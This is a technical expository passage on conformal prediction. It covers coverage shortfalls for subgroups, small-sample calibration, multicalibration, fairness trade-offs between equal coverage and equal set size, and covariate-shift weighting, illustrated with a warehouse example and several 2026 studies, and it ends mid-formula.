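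A shared correction is too small for a group whose largest errors are larger than those of the population as a whole. Suppose the warehouse's forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 units for established products and 16.2 units for new ones. If new products are a tenth of the total, the shared 90% interval extends 17.5 units either side of the forecast. That covers 92% of outcomes for established products and 72% for new ones, as in the opening example. For 90% coverage in each group, the interval would need to extend 26.7 units either side for new products and only 16.4 for established ones.

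More data does not reduce the shortfall. With a million past cases instead of a thousand, the warehouse would estimate the 17.5 more precisely, but coverage for new products would stay at 72%. The only limit on the shortfall is the bound derived above, that a group's miss rate is at most α/π. The group's coverage can therefore be at most α/π − α = α(1 − π)/π below target.

Calibrating on the group alone removes this error but needs enough past cases. Suppose the warehouse has only ten past forecasts for new products and wants a 95% interval. The conformal rule then requires the 11th smallest score, but there are only ten, so the standard method returns an infinite interval. Zhong and colleagues consider an infinite interval useless to a doctor and use the largest score instead.

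By the rank argument, the new score exceeds all ten past scores with probability 1/11, so an interval labeled 95% has coverage of 10/11, or 90.9%. When n past cases are too few for the target, coverage is n/(n + 1). This formula gives 50% for one case, 83% for five, 90% for nine and 95% for 19. Using the largest score keeps the interval finite but no longer guarantees the target coverage, and a user can't tell this from the interval itself.

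The formula fits the Alzheimer's data closely. For one forecaster and one cohort at the 95% level, observed coverage across 1,346 calibration sets of various sizes differed from the formula's value for each size by an average of 0.2 percentage points.

Having too few cases is a bigger problem at a nominal level of 95% than at 90%, because the method needs 19 cases instead of nine. The heavy tail usually matters more at 90%, where the shared interval is narrower. In the warehouse example, shared 95% intervals would cover about 81% of outcomes for new products, a shortfall of 14 points compared with 18 at the 90% level. An audit at only one level can therefore understate either problem.

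### High-risk Alzheimer's patients

Zhong and colleagues use data from a single visit to forecast how Alzheimer's disease will develop. Their models predict biomarkers such as brain proteins and memory test scores 12, 24 and 48 months ahead. An interval counts as covering a visit only if it contains every biomarker measured at that visit.

The study tested two very different forecasting models on two samples of research volunteers, 400 people from ADNI and 658 from OASIS-3. It checked coverage by nine attributes: two measures of genetic risk, three of clinical severity, and sex, age, education and race. For eight of these, the highest-risk group, such as people aged 80 or over, was named before coverage was examined. Sex has no such group, so men were chosen by convention. One attribute was not available in OASIS-3, which left 17 groups across the two samples, or 68 combinations with two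 models and two nominal levels.

In 57 of the 68 combinations, standard practice left the group more than a percentage point short of its target, even though overall coverage was as stated. The paper's abstract attributes all 57 shortfalls to the shared interval, but the results don't support that. For the one forecaster whose results the paper reports in full, the shared interval fell short in 44% of combinations and the separately calibrated one in 71%. The 57 must be the number of combinations where at least one of the two methods fell short.

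With the shared interval, groups at high clinical or genetic risk were on average 6.1 points below target (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9). Demographic groups were on target on average because misses in opposite directions cancelled out, as in the warehouse's total. People aged 80 or over were about 5 points below target and people with little education up to 9 points below, while other groups were above it.

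The next table shows four of the ADNI groups. APOE4 is a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, and the severity rating is a clinical score for dementia.

| Group (test visits) | Nominal coverage | Shared interval | Calibrated separately | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of APOE4 (45) | 90% | 86.7% | 55.6% | 91.1% |
| Two copies of APOE4 (45) | 95% | 95.6% | 57.8% | 93.3% |
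| Severity rating above 4 (40) | 90% | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.0% |
| Severity rating above 4 (40) | 95% | 87.5% | 72.5% | 95.0% |
| Aged 80 or over (103) | 90% | 85.4% | 89.3% | 93.2% |
| Aged 80 or over (103) | 95% | 97.1% | 92.2% | 96.1% |
| Men (277) | 90% | 90.6% | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| Men (277) | 95% | 97.8% | 93.5% | 96.0% |

People with two copies of APOE4 had the worst coverage after separate calibration, at 56% and 58%. The formula gives 50% coverage with one past case and 67% with two, so their calibration sets must often have been tiny. Raising the target from 90% to 95% made almost no difference, because with fewer than nine past cases the method uses the largest score at both levels.

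The repair has three steps:

1. Calibrate each group separately, which deals with the heavy tail.
2. Enlarge each group's calibration set. The researchers had divided the patients into ten parts and trained a model for each part on other patients. They now pooled the errors from all the parts except the one under test, which raised the typical calibration set from about 17 visits to about 78.
3. Never let a group's correction fall below the shared one.

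The order of the steps matters, because pooling without separate calibration reduced the coverage of 90% intervals from 82.5% to 75.0% for patients with a severity rating above 4. The original shared intervals had been about 10% wider than the pooled ones, partly by chance because the samples were small, and the additional data removed that extra width. Pooling with separate calibration brought coverage to 90.0%.

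Across the 17 groups, the full repair raised coverage by an average of 4.3 percentage points compared with the shared interval and 9.5 points compared with separate calibration alone. For the forecaster whose results were reported in full, 91% of the combinations reached their target. The typical interval was 1.2 times as wide as a pooled shared interval, but patients with a severity rating above 4 needed intervals 2.1 times as wide at the 90% level.

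These gains are based on few patients. The severity group had 40 visits, so the improvement from 82.5% to 90.0% means that three more visits were covered. Averages over many groups are stronger evidence for the repair than any single row. Pooling also has a weaker theoretical guarantee than a separate calibration set, since at a nominal 90% it guarantees somewhat less than 80% overall coverage. The measured coverage was much better, but this isn't guaranteed at another hospital.

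Intervals were even harder to calibrate for patients in two high-risk groups. Among those with both APOE4 and a severity rating above 4, the pooled shared interval covered only 64% of visits at a nominal 90%. Calibrating on APOE4 alone raised this only to 73%, because the tail from the severe cases remained. Calibrating on the combination left about 12 past cases to calibrate on. At a nominal 95%, even the full repair covered 91%, close to the formula's maximum of 12/13 (92%), so reaching 95% would require more patients.

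### Twelve groups in an opinion survey

Rafe and Das reached a less encouraging conclusion about separate calibration in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (May 2026). They predicted how 4,591 US adults answered a Pew Research Center question about whether AI will have a positive or negative effect. The answer has five levels, so each forecast is a set of levels that should contain the person's answer 90% of the time. They divided respondents into 12 groups by race and education, and repeated the experiment on 100 random splits into training, calibration and test data. Each group had 32 to 355 calibration cases.

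With one shared threshold, Rafe and Das's best model covered 90.5% of answers overall. Average group coverage over the 100 splits ranged from 86.7% for Black college graduates to 92.3% for respondents in the "Asian or other" category with some college education. The gap between the best- and worst-covered groups within each split averaged 13.5 points. Separate calibration increased this average to 14.7 points and made the sets slightly larger.

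| Calibration | Lowest group average | Highest group average | Average gap within a split | Average levels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 86.7% | 92.3% | 13.5 points | 3.24 |
| Separate | 89.7% | 93.5% | 14.7 points | 3.28 |
| Blended | 89.5% | 92.9% | 13.3 points | 3.25 |

Separate calibration raised the lowest group average from 86.7% to 89.7%, almost to the target, and narrowed the range of the averages from 5.6 to 3.8 points (first two columns). It therefore corrected the systematic error, as the theory predicts, even though the gap in a typical split got worse (third column).

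Chance explains most of the discrepancy. In a test group of 32 people, measured coverage can easily be 5 points above or below the group's true coverage. With 12 groups of these sizes, the best and worst would differ by about 12 points in a typical split even if every group's true coverage were 90%. The measured gap without survey weights was 11.5 points, and a gap of that size in one test set is not evidence of unequal treatment.

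The increase under separate calibration is still a real drawback, because each group's threshold now depends on a small sample. For a group with 45 calibration cases, such as the Black graduates, the Beta distribution given earlier implies that the threshold's long-run coverage varies by about 4 points from one calibration set to another. The shared threshold was only 3.3 points off for them. In all 12 groups, the variation that separate calibration adds is larger than the error it removes. A provider calibrates only once, so it may do better with the shared threshold.

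The blended method in the last row sets each group's threshold between the shared value and the group's own value. The group's own value gets a weight of n/(n + 50), where n is the group's number of calibration cases. This weight is 39% for the smallest group and 88% for the largest. The method kept most of the improvement in the group averages without widening the gap, but it has no formal guarantee.

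Separate calibration widened the gap for all three models that used information about the respondents, but narrowed it from 13.8 to 10.9 points for a baseline that gave everyone the same probabilities. Rafe and Das suggest that a better model is confident in different ways in different groups, which makes thresholds set from small samples less stable. Their results are consistent with that but don't isolate it as the cause.

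### Image classes with no coverage at all

The largest shortfalls come from image recognition. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, studied CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, three families of models that match images to text labels without task-specific training. They calibrated prediction sets on ordinary photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, then tested them on about 50 sketches of each kind.

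Average coverage fell only from 90% to about 86%, but the worst class had 0% coverage, and between 10% and 12% of classes were below 70%. Chance cannot explain so many classes below 70%. In simulations where every class had a true coverage of 90%, at least one of the 1,000 classes fell below 70% only 2.5% of the time.

The prediction set contained the correct label 97% to 99% of the time when the model's top guess was right, but only 65% to 75% of the time when it was wrong. Coverage is therefore lower for classes that the model rarely recognises, but the many easy classes outweigh them in the average.

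Mondrian calibration by class raised the worst class's coverage on photographs from about 20% to between 52% and 55%, but on sketches the worst class stayed at zero. A class that is hard to recognise in a photograph need not be hard in a sketch, and the thresholds learned from photographs were almost unrelated to those the sketches needed. None of Sharma and Dutta's measurements on photographs, including each class's accuracy and coverage, usefully predicted which classes would fail on sketches.

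Calibrating on labelled sketches raised coverage for the worst class to 75%, which is about as high as can be expected given the random variation from so few test images per class. But the method needs many labelled sketches. With five or fewer per class, it has to return all 1,000 labels, and with 15 per class, or 15,000 in total, coverage for the worst class reached only about 53%. The rank argument gives an average of 15/16 (94%) for a single class, but the lowest of 1,000 noisy results is far below that average.

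Raising the overall coverage target failed too. For CLIP, a target of 99.9% raised the worst class's coverage to only 31%, with prediction sets that averaged 453 labels. Even at that target, the bound α/π allows a single class to be missed every time, because each class is 0.1% of the images and the 0.1% that are missed could all belong to one class.

Larger models were no better in this respect. The biggest SigLIP model recognised 73% of the sketches, up from 66% for the smallest, but 11% of its classes still had coverage below 70%. Coverage can also fall short for some classes when the calibration and test images come from the same source. On one such dataset, photographs of 196 car models, CLIP had 90% coverage on average but only 18% for its worst class. The more accurate OpenCLIP and SigLIP had much smaller shortfalls on the car photographs, and all three models had negligible shortfalls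 on a dataset of common foods.

Unlike the groups of patients and survey respondents, these groups are defined by an image's true class, which is unknown when the model makes its prediction. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) shows that Mondrian calibration can still guarantee coverage for each true class. But low coverage in a class doesn't always mean that the model's probabilities are wrong. Suppose 95% of the animals in a certain kind of picture are cats and 5% are lynxes, and the model assigns those probabilities. A set that contains only "cat" covers 95% of the pictures and none of the lynxes. Sorting language-model questions by their true answers produced the same selection effect. The low coverage still matters to a doctor screening for a rare disease, because the patients who have the disease are the ones such a set misses.

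### Patterns across the studies

In all three studies, some groups had poor coverage even though the average was close to the target. These groups also tended to have worse predictions. In the Alzheimer's study, the correlation between the size of a group's largest errors and its coverage was −0.83. Among the sketches, the correlation between a class's accuracy and its coverage was about 0.7. The link was weaker in the survey. The model was most overconfident for Hispanic college graduates, whose coverage was below target at 88.7%, but coverage was lowest for Black graduates, for whom the model was only moderately overconfident.

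The affected groups differed across studies. Clinical severity mattered more than race among the Alzheimer's patients, but in the survey the four groups below target were all Black or Hispanic. The affected group isn't always one that people think of as disadvantaged. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses US survey data on how much medical care people receive, in which white respondents have the heavier tail. Intervals calibrated only on non-white respondents were too narrow for white respondents. An auditor who checks only minorities would miss this. Checking only listed attributes would also miss groups that nobody has named, which need other tests.

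Results for separate calibration also varied, mainly with the size of the shortfall and the number of past cases. In simulations with four US regions as groups, *pintervals* (2026) found that calibrating by group brought each region's coverage much closer to nominal. In the Alzheimer's study, separate calibration worked once the typical calibration set had 78 visits. With that many visits, coverage at a nominal 90% varies by about 3 points, half the average clinical shortfall. In the survey, the shortfalls were smaller than the variation in coverage.

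Reliable coverage is harder to achieve for finer groups. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (Zhong, Tai and colleagues, 2026) found that shared calibration on hospital records gave 91% coverage overall, but coverage within groups was on average 27 points away from the 90% target. Protecting coverage for every combination of race, sex and insurance status reduced that average only to 20 points and increased the size of the prediction sets from 1.2 labels to 2.8.

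## Guaranteeing coverage for many groups and what it costs

Dividing cases into finer and finer groups leads towards conditional coverage, which requires the stated coverage among cases with exactly the same features. A forecast with conditional coverage would also have the stated coverage in every group defined by those features. But no method can guarantee conditional coverage with useful intervals without assumptions about the data, so researchers have looked for weaker guarantees that hold for many groups at once.

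### Why no method can guarantee conditional coverage

The impossibility result comes from *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* and 2014 work by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman. Suppose a method guarantees at least 90% coverage for every combination of features, whatever distribution the data come from. If some feature is continuous, like temperature, so that no exact combination repeats, the method's intervals must have infinite expected length at almost every combination.

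The proof relies on changes to the distribution that are very hard to detect from the data. Suppose the warehouse has records for 1,000 days, with features measured to many decimal places, and consider a neighbourhood around tomorrow's features so small that only one day in a million falls in it. The chance that any recorded day falls there is about 0.1%, so the records almost certainly look the same whether demand in that neighbourhood is near 100, near 10,000 or near any other number. The method must return the same interval in all these cases, and to keep its guarantee, it must achieve 90% coverage in each. Every possible number must therefore have about a 90% chance of lying in the interval. No method with finite intervals can meet this requirement, but the trivial forecaster described earlier does so by choosing at random between infinite and empty ranges.

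Conditional coverage can still be good despite the theorem. The ideal forecaster in the earlier simulation has perfect conditional coverage because it predicts from the true distribution. *Conformal Prediction* lists knowing the distribution as one exception and cases whose exact features have a positive probability of recurring as another. For example, if the warehouse's only feature is the weekday, calibrating on past Mondays can guarantee coverage for the next one.

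Assuming smoothness also helps. If demand changes gradually with temperature, days at 20.1 degrees are informative about a day at 20.2. Lei and Wasserman built intervals with guaranteed coverage in local regions of the feature space. Under mild regularity conditions, these intervals approach conditional coverage as the amount of data grows. However, the warehouse cannot use its records to confirm that demand is smooth where it has no data.

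A provider could instead promise coverage in every group above some minimum size, without naming the groups. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* studies this weaker promise. As *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) points out, ordinary conformal prediction at a stricter level always satisfies it. The 99.5% intervals in the previous section were an example, but they were usually too wide to be useful. To get narrower intervals, the provider has to choose which groups to protect.

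### A threshold that depends on overlapping groups

Separate calibration puts each case in exactly one group, but a product can be new, on promotion and sold in a coastal store at once. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, most of which would have too few past cases. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives a method that guarantees coverage for each of the 20 overlapping groups, two per attribute, without splitting the data into combinations.

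They start from another way of writing conditional coverage. Let "covered" be 1 if the interval contains the outcome and 0 if it doesn't, and let f be any function that gives each case a weight based on its features. Conditional coverage holds exactly when, for every f,

average of f × (covered − (1 − α)) = 0

If the weight f is 1 for every case, the equation requires only marginal coverage. If f is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, the equation requires coverage in that group. A provider can choose a limited class of weights between these extremes. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes this approach as partly bypassing the impossibility result.

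Ordinary conformal prediction widens every interval by the same threshold, c. Gibbs and colleagues let the threshold depend on the groups. With two groups it might be

threshold = b₀ + b₁ (if the product is new) + b₂ (if it is on promotion)

They choose the three coefficients by minimising the pinball loss between the thresholds and the scores of past cases, at level 1 − α. The fit also includes the new case, so for each possible outcome they compute its score, add it to the past scores and refit. They keep the outcome in the interval if its score is no larger than the refitted threshold for the new case. A faster algorithm gives the same interval without refitting for every possible outcome.

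The method relies on the property of the pinball loss derived in the first section. Changing b₁ moves the threshold only for new products, and the loss changes in proportion to their coverage minus 1 − α. At the minimum, no small change can lower the loss, so coverage among new products in the fitted data equals 1 − α, apart from scores exactly on the threshold. The same holds for b₂ and promotions, even though the groups overlap. Since the fit treats the new case just like the past ones, exchangeability gives it the same coverage on average.

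For J groups, n past cases and a group with a share π of all cases, the guarantee is

1 − α ≤ coverage in the group ≤ 1 − α + J / ((n + 1) · π)

The lower limit requires only that the cases are independent draws from one distribution. The upper limit also requires the scores to have a continuous distribution. With 20 groups and 10,000 past cases, nominal 90% intervals cover between 90% and 92% of outcomes in a group that makes up a tenth of the total. With 100 groups instead, the upper limit reaches 100% and no longer constrains the width of the intervals.

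Adding groups eventually makes the intervals useless. Once the regression has as many independent coefficients as cases, it can fit every score exactly for any assumed outcome of the new case, so the interval is infinite. Gibbs and colleagues also have a randomised version with exactly 1 − α coverage for any number of groups, but with that many coefficients it behaves just like the trivial forecaster.

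The guarantee also applies only to the groups on the list. If the list has new products and promotions, coverage can still be poor for new products on promotion unless the provider adds that combination as a third group.

### Violent crime rates and the choice of groups

Gibbs and colleagues tested the method on 1,994 communities, predicting violent crime per person from population, unemployment, income, age and racial make-up. They used 650 communities for training, 650 for calibration and 694 for testing, and repeated the experiment on 200 random splits. They mainly wanted coverage to hold across communities with different racial make-ups, so they measured it with each community weighted by its percentage of Black, White, Hispanic or Asian residents. When the weight is the percentage of Black residents, a community that is 40% Black counts four times as much as one that is 10% Black.

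Ordinary conformal intervals reached the 90% target overall but not under the four racial weightings. The new method reached it in every case. It also improved coverage in the 50%, 30% and 10% of communities with the highest share of each racial group, although the researchers had not put these sets of communities on the list.

For the features they considered less important, such as age and income, they added a flexible term to the threshold and penalised it to keep it from fitting every score. Coverage is no longer exact with the penalty, but the penalty's effect on coverage can be estimated from the fitted model. By these estimates, the intervals would cover too few outcomes in older communities and too many in those with high median incomes. A buyer could check such estimates before relying on the intervals.

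In *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction*, van der Laan and Alaa (2024) caution that when a model has many features, intervals with a meaningful guarantee over all of them may be too wide for decisions. They instead guarantee coverage among cases with the same prediction, which is a single number however many features the model has. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) train a second model to estimate how likely a classifier is to be right. They then apply the method of Gibbs and colleagues to six overlapping groups, defined by cut-offs at 50%, 70% and 90% in that estimate. This directs the guarantee to cases where the classifier is likely to fail, but adding cut-offs makes the prediction sets more conservative. In *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues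 (2026) use an algorithm to find the groups, which could help when nobody knows in advance who is badly covered.

### Quantile multicalibration

Errors can also cancel within a group, for example when its narrow intervals cover too few outcomes and its wide ones cover too many. *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Jung, Noarov and colleagues, 2022) rules this out by requiring correct coverage for each combination of group and threshold. If the score is the absolute forecast error, the threshold is half the width of the interval. For new products, intervals of ±20 units must then have 90% coverage, and so must intervals of ±40. The trivial forecaster fails this test because its infinite ranges have 100% coverage and its empty ones have 0%.

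Let P(g, v) be the share of all cases that belong to group g and have threshold v, and let c(g, v) be the coverage among them. The thresholds are quantile multicalibrated to a tolerance ε if, for every group on the list,

sum over v of P(g, v) · (c(g, v) − (1 − α))² ≤ ε

The coverage error for any combination is therefore at most √(ε / P(g, v)). With ε at 0.0001, coverage can be off by at most 2 percentage points for a combination that makes up a quarter of all cases, but by up to 10 for one that makes up 1%.

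The algorithm starts from any set of thresholds, rounds them to a fixed grid, and repeats three steps until every group meets the tolerance:

1. Find the combination of group and threshold that contributes most to the sum.
2. Shift the threshold for those cases by the number of grid steps that brings their coverage closest to 1 − α.
3. Measure coverage again for every group.

Suppose new products make up 5% of cases, and their intervals of ±20 units have 80% coverage. They contribute 0.05 × 0.1² = 0.0005 to the sum. If their forecast errors are normally distributed, widening the intervals to about ±26 raises coverage to 90%. Some of these products are also on promotion, so widening their intervals also changes coverage in the promotion group, which a later round may have to correct.

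Each correction lowers the average pinball loss, which can't fall below zero, so the corrections must end if each one lowers the loss by at least some fixed amount. To find such an amount, Jung and colleagues scale the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that their density never exceeds some number ρ. Removing a coverage error of e then takes a shift of at least e/ρ. The reduction in loss is the area under the graph of coverage error against shift as the error shrinks to zero. This area is at least that of a triangle with height e and base e/ρ, or e²/(2ρ). After allowing for the grid, they prove that each round lowers the average loss over all cases by at least ε²/(32ρ³), so the algorithm stops within 32ρ³/ε² rounds.

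In practice the algorithm stops much sooner. In the researchers' main simulation, ten yes-or-no features defined 20 overlapping groups, and outcomes were noisier in some groups than in others. They calibrated on 15,000 cases, tested on 20,000 and repeated the experiment 50 times with a 90% target. The algorithm needed about 46 rounds on average, and coverage in every group stayed within about 1 percentage point of the target. A single threshold covered too little in the noisy groups and too much in the others. An older method, which gives each case the widest threshold of any group it belongs to, covered too much in nearly every group.

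They also predicted incomes from census data in the ten largest US states, with groups defined by race and sex. In California, the algorithm took about 11 rounds and achieved almost perfect coverage in every group.

The simulation's conditions were favourable because each group contained half the cases, or about 7,500 for calibration. The groups of patients and survey respondents in the previous section had far fewer. The formal guarantee for new data is also much weaker than the results suggest. Even with 20 groups, a loose tolerance of 0.01 and ρ at its minimum of 1, the worst-case theorem requires more than a billion billion calibration cases.

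A simpler algorithm from the same paper, which fits one coefficient per group and ignores thresholds, had slightly better group coverage in both experiments. Gibbs and colleagues later modified this regression by including the new case in the fit. They found that the original version's coverage is noticeably too low when the number of coefficients reaches 5% or 10% of the number of calibration cases. That ratio was only about 0.1% in the simulation by Jung and colleagues. The modified version is safer when there are few past cases per group.

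### Whether equal coverage is fair

Romano, Barber and colleagues proposed equal coverage as a standard of fairness in *With Malice Toward None*. By this standard, a hospital's 90% intervals should be as reliable for one group of patients as for another. They also regard the wider intervals for badly predicted groups as an advantage. Many researchers have since accepted equal coverage as a standard.

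Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, object that coverage does not measure the outcomes of the decisions people make with prediction sets. Earlier experiments had found that the accuracy of those decisions depends more on the size of the sets than on their coverage. Equalizing coverage usually requires larger sets for the group that is harder to predict and smaller sets for the easier one. The researchers therefore predicted that equalizing coverage would help most where the model was already good.

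They registered this prediction in advance and tested it in randomised trials with 600 paid participants, 200 for each of three tasks. Depending on the task, participants chose one of 20 occupations for a person in a photograph shown for one second, one of ten occupations for the subject of a short biography, or one of eight emotions for a voice recording. The groups were four age categories in the photograph task, and men and women in the other two. Each participant answered 50 questions after 20 practice rounds, which gave 30,000 responses.

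A quarter of the participants in each task had no help. The others saw prediction sets with a nominal coverage of 90%, built in one of three ways: with a shared threshold, with a separate threshold for each group to equalise coverage, or with a non-conformal method that fixes the average size of the sets. For each group, the researchers estimated the odds ratio of a correct answer with the sets compared with no help, then divided the largest ratio by the smallest. The last column of the table shows the result, where 1 means that all groups benefited equally.

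| Task | Prediction sets | Largest coverage gap between groups | Largest gap in average set size | Ratio of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Shared threshold | 11.4 points | 0.75 labels | 1.26 |
| Photographs | Equal coverage | 2.6 points | 3.16 labels | 1.51 |
| Photographs | Fixed average size | 5.8 points | 1.10 labels | 1.11 |
| Biographies | Shared threshold | 2.7 points | 0.03 labels | 1.12 |
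| Biographies | Equal coverage | 0.0 points | 0.43 labels | 1.33 |
| Biographies | Fixed average size | 3.3 points | 0.01 labels | 1.34 |
| Voice recordings | Shared threshold | 3.9 points | 0.07 labels | 1.01 |
| Voice recordings | Equal coverage | 0.6 points | 0.71 labels | 1.28 |
| Voice recordings | Fixed average size | 2.8 points | 0.12 labels | 1.02 |

In all three tasks, the benefits were less equal with equalised coverage than with a shared threshold. For photographs of older people, the odds ratio fell from 1.08 with the shared threshold to 0.91 with equal coverage, so participants did slightly worse than those without help, although the difference was not statistically significant. For photographs of younger people, the odds ratio rose from 1.34 to 1.37.

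The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The ratio compares the most helped group with the least helped, so chance alone pushes it above 1. The researchers report it only as a descriptive figure and don't test whether the treatments differ. If equal coverage had no effect, the results on all three tasks would still match the prediction one time in eight.

The table also only partly supports Cresswell and colleagues' recommendation to equalise set sizes instead of coverage. For biographies, the sets with a fixed average size had the smallest size gap but the least equal benefits. For photographs, they had a larger size gap than the sets with a shared threshold but more equal benefits. Set size may explain why equal coverage did badly, but it doesn't explain how the other two methods ranked.

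In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with language models in place of people, for as little as one dollar per 60,000 answers. Equal coverage again made benefits less equal in all three tasks, but the size of the effect often differed from that found with people. For biographies, the ratio of benefits rose from 1.12 to 1.33 with people but only from 1.07 to 1.08 with the language model. For voice recordings, the ratio rose much more with the model than with people, from 1.11 to 1.79.

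In an experiment that added a fourth task, predicting income brackets, and compared five methods of building the sets, larger gaps in set size went with less equal benefits in every task, while larger gaps in coverage went with more equal benefits. Each trend rests on only five methods, and the methods that narrowed one gap tended to widen the other, so the experiment can't show which gap matters. Liu and colleagues recommend giving labels of similar difficulty a shared threshold rather than setting thresholds by demographic group.

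### Equal coverage against equal size

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction* that exactly equal coverage and equal average set size are in general incompatible. In the previous section's warehouse example, 90% coverage required intervals of ±26.7 units for new products but only ±16.4 for established ones, so equal coverage requires unequal widths. If both groups get ±20 units, coverage is about 78% for new products and 95% for established ones. Any shared interval between ±16.4 and ±26.7 units leaves new products below the 90% target and established products above it.

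The proof that equal coverage leads to unequal sizes assumes that groups requiring a larger threshold would also have larger sets under a shared threshold. The conflict can also be very small. Gao and colleagues measured it on three datasets, as a root-mean-square average over groups. The second column gives the change in average set size when they replaced a shared threshold with separate ones, and the third gives the coverage error after they equalised set sizes.

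| Dataset and groups | Change in set size from equal coverage | Coverage error from equal sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, men and women | 0.005 labels | 0.2 points |
| Sentence pairs, ten genres | 0.05 labels | 2.1 points |
| Photographs, four age categories | 0.17 labels | 2.0 points |

Cresswell and colleagues used the same collection of photographs and image model, yet equalising coverage widened their gap in set size by 2.4 labels. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the large difference suggests that much of their gap came from how they built and calibrated the sets rather than from an unavoidable conflict.

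The theorem also concerns exact coverage, whereas a conformal guarantee only sets a minimum. If every product gets ±26.7 units, the widths are equal and both groups have at least 90% coverage. Established products then have 99% coverage, with intervals about 60% wider than 90% coverage requires. This nominally satisfies both standards, but it makes the forecasts worse for established products without improving them for the other group.

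### Reliability and benefit

The two sides agree on the mathematics but apply different standards of fairness. Romano, Barber and colleagues see a prediction set as a statement about a person that should be equally reliable for everyone, while Cresswell and colleagues see it as an aid that should help everyone equally. Liu and colleagues call the first kind of standard procedural fairness and the second substantive fairness. Gao and colleagues decline to say which is right.

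The choice depends partly on who acts on the set. A robot's path planner applies the set's limits directly, so a miss can cause a collision. The earlier bound on the rate of harm protects a group only if coverage holds in that group, and giving every pedestrian a circle of the same size would put more of the risk on those whose movements are hardest to predict. The participants in the human experiment could see the photograph and choose an answer outside the set, so a short list that sometimes missed the right answer could be more useful to them than a long one that nearly always included it.

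Participants in the trials also had to pick one answer immediately. A doctor who receives a long list of possible diagnoses can order another test, as in the X-ray example, and the length of the list is a reason to do so. Participants couldn't do this, so the trials don't show that equal coverage would harm patients whose doctors can order more tests.

A provider can equalize benefits across groups by helping everyone less. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a method that limits the size of each set gave the most equal benefits for photographs and biographies, but it improved accuracy less than the other methods. An evaluator who compares benefits between groups should therefore also report the size of those benefits.

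Some of the extra width that equal coverage imposes is avoidable. Gao, Gilbert and Han (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Efficiency in Conformal Inference*, attribute excessively wide sets for underrepresented groups to small samples. A doctor who takes that width as a sign that the patient is unpredictable will be misled, because it comes from a shortage of calibration data and would shrink with more past cases from the group.

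## Drift, selection and missing outcomes

The conformal guarantees described so far require past cases to resemble new ones, and in deployment they often don't. Conditions change after calibration, users act on only some of the forecasts, and some outcomes are never recorded. A published coverage figure can therefore be accurate but still a poor guide to the cases users act on.

### When the mix of cases changes

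In an earlier example, a shared interval of ±17.5 units covered 92% of outcomes for a warehouse's established products and 72% for its new ones. New products were a tenth of the total, so overall coverage was 90%. Suppose the warehouse now adds enough new products that they make up 40% of the total. Overall coverage falls to 0.6 × 92% + 0.4 × 72% = 84%, although the model predicts each kind of product as well as before. This is an example of covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same.

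Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee by weighting the past cases. A past case's weight is the share that cases like it have now, divided by the share they had at calibration. Each new product gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4 and each established one 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. The warehouse sorts its past scores as usual, but adds up weights instead of counting cases, and takes the smallest score at which the running total reaches 90% of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the case being predicted, just as the ordinary rule uses n + 1 instead of n. With plenty of past cases, the interval widens to about ±21 units. Coverage then averages 90% in the new mix, but it is 96% for established products and only 80% for new ones.

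Weighting also makes the calibration set effectively smaller. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective size as the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. For 900 established products and 100 new ones, the effective size is 500, so coverage varies between calibration sets about as much as it would with 500 unweighted cases.

A provider rarely knows the weights exactly. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate them by training a classifier to tell new inputs from calibration inputs. If the classifier gives a case probability p of being new, its weight is p/(1 − p). The method requires the features of many new cases but not their outcomes. They tested it on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with an artificial shift and a 90% coverage target, and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits.

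| Test cases and method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| No shift, ordinary method | 90.2% |
| Shift, ordinary method | 82.2% |
| Shift, true weights | 90.8% |
| Shift, estimated weights | 91.0% |

The data had only five features, and weights are much harder to estimate when there are hundreds. Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024), in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, quote a bound by Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès: coverage falls short by at most half the average absolute difference between the estimated and true weights, once both are scaled to average 1. If the warehouse thought that new products were 25% of the mix when they were actually 40%, the bound on the loss would be 15 points, but the actual loss would be under 3. Bhattacharyya and Barber prove far tighter bounds for shifts like this one, where only the shares of known groups change.

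Weights cannot help with kinds of cases missing from the calibration set, or when the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. If a competitor closes and demand for every product jumps, the warehouse needs outcomes from the new conditions. The method of Zhou and colleagues, described earlier, uses a small labelled sample from the new population to restore average coverage there, without assuming anything about what changed.

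### Adjusting the interval after every outcome

Where outcomes arrive one after another, a system can keep correcting itself. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miss rate α with a working rate α_t and update it after each outcome:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ · (α − miss_t)

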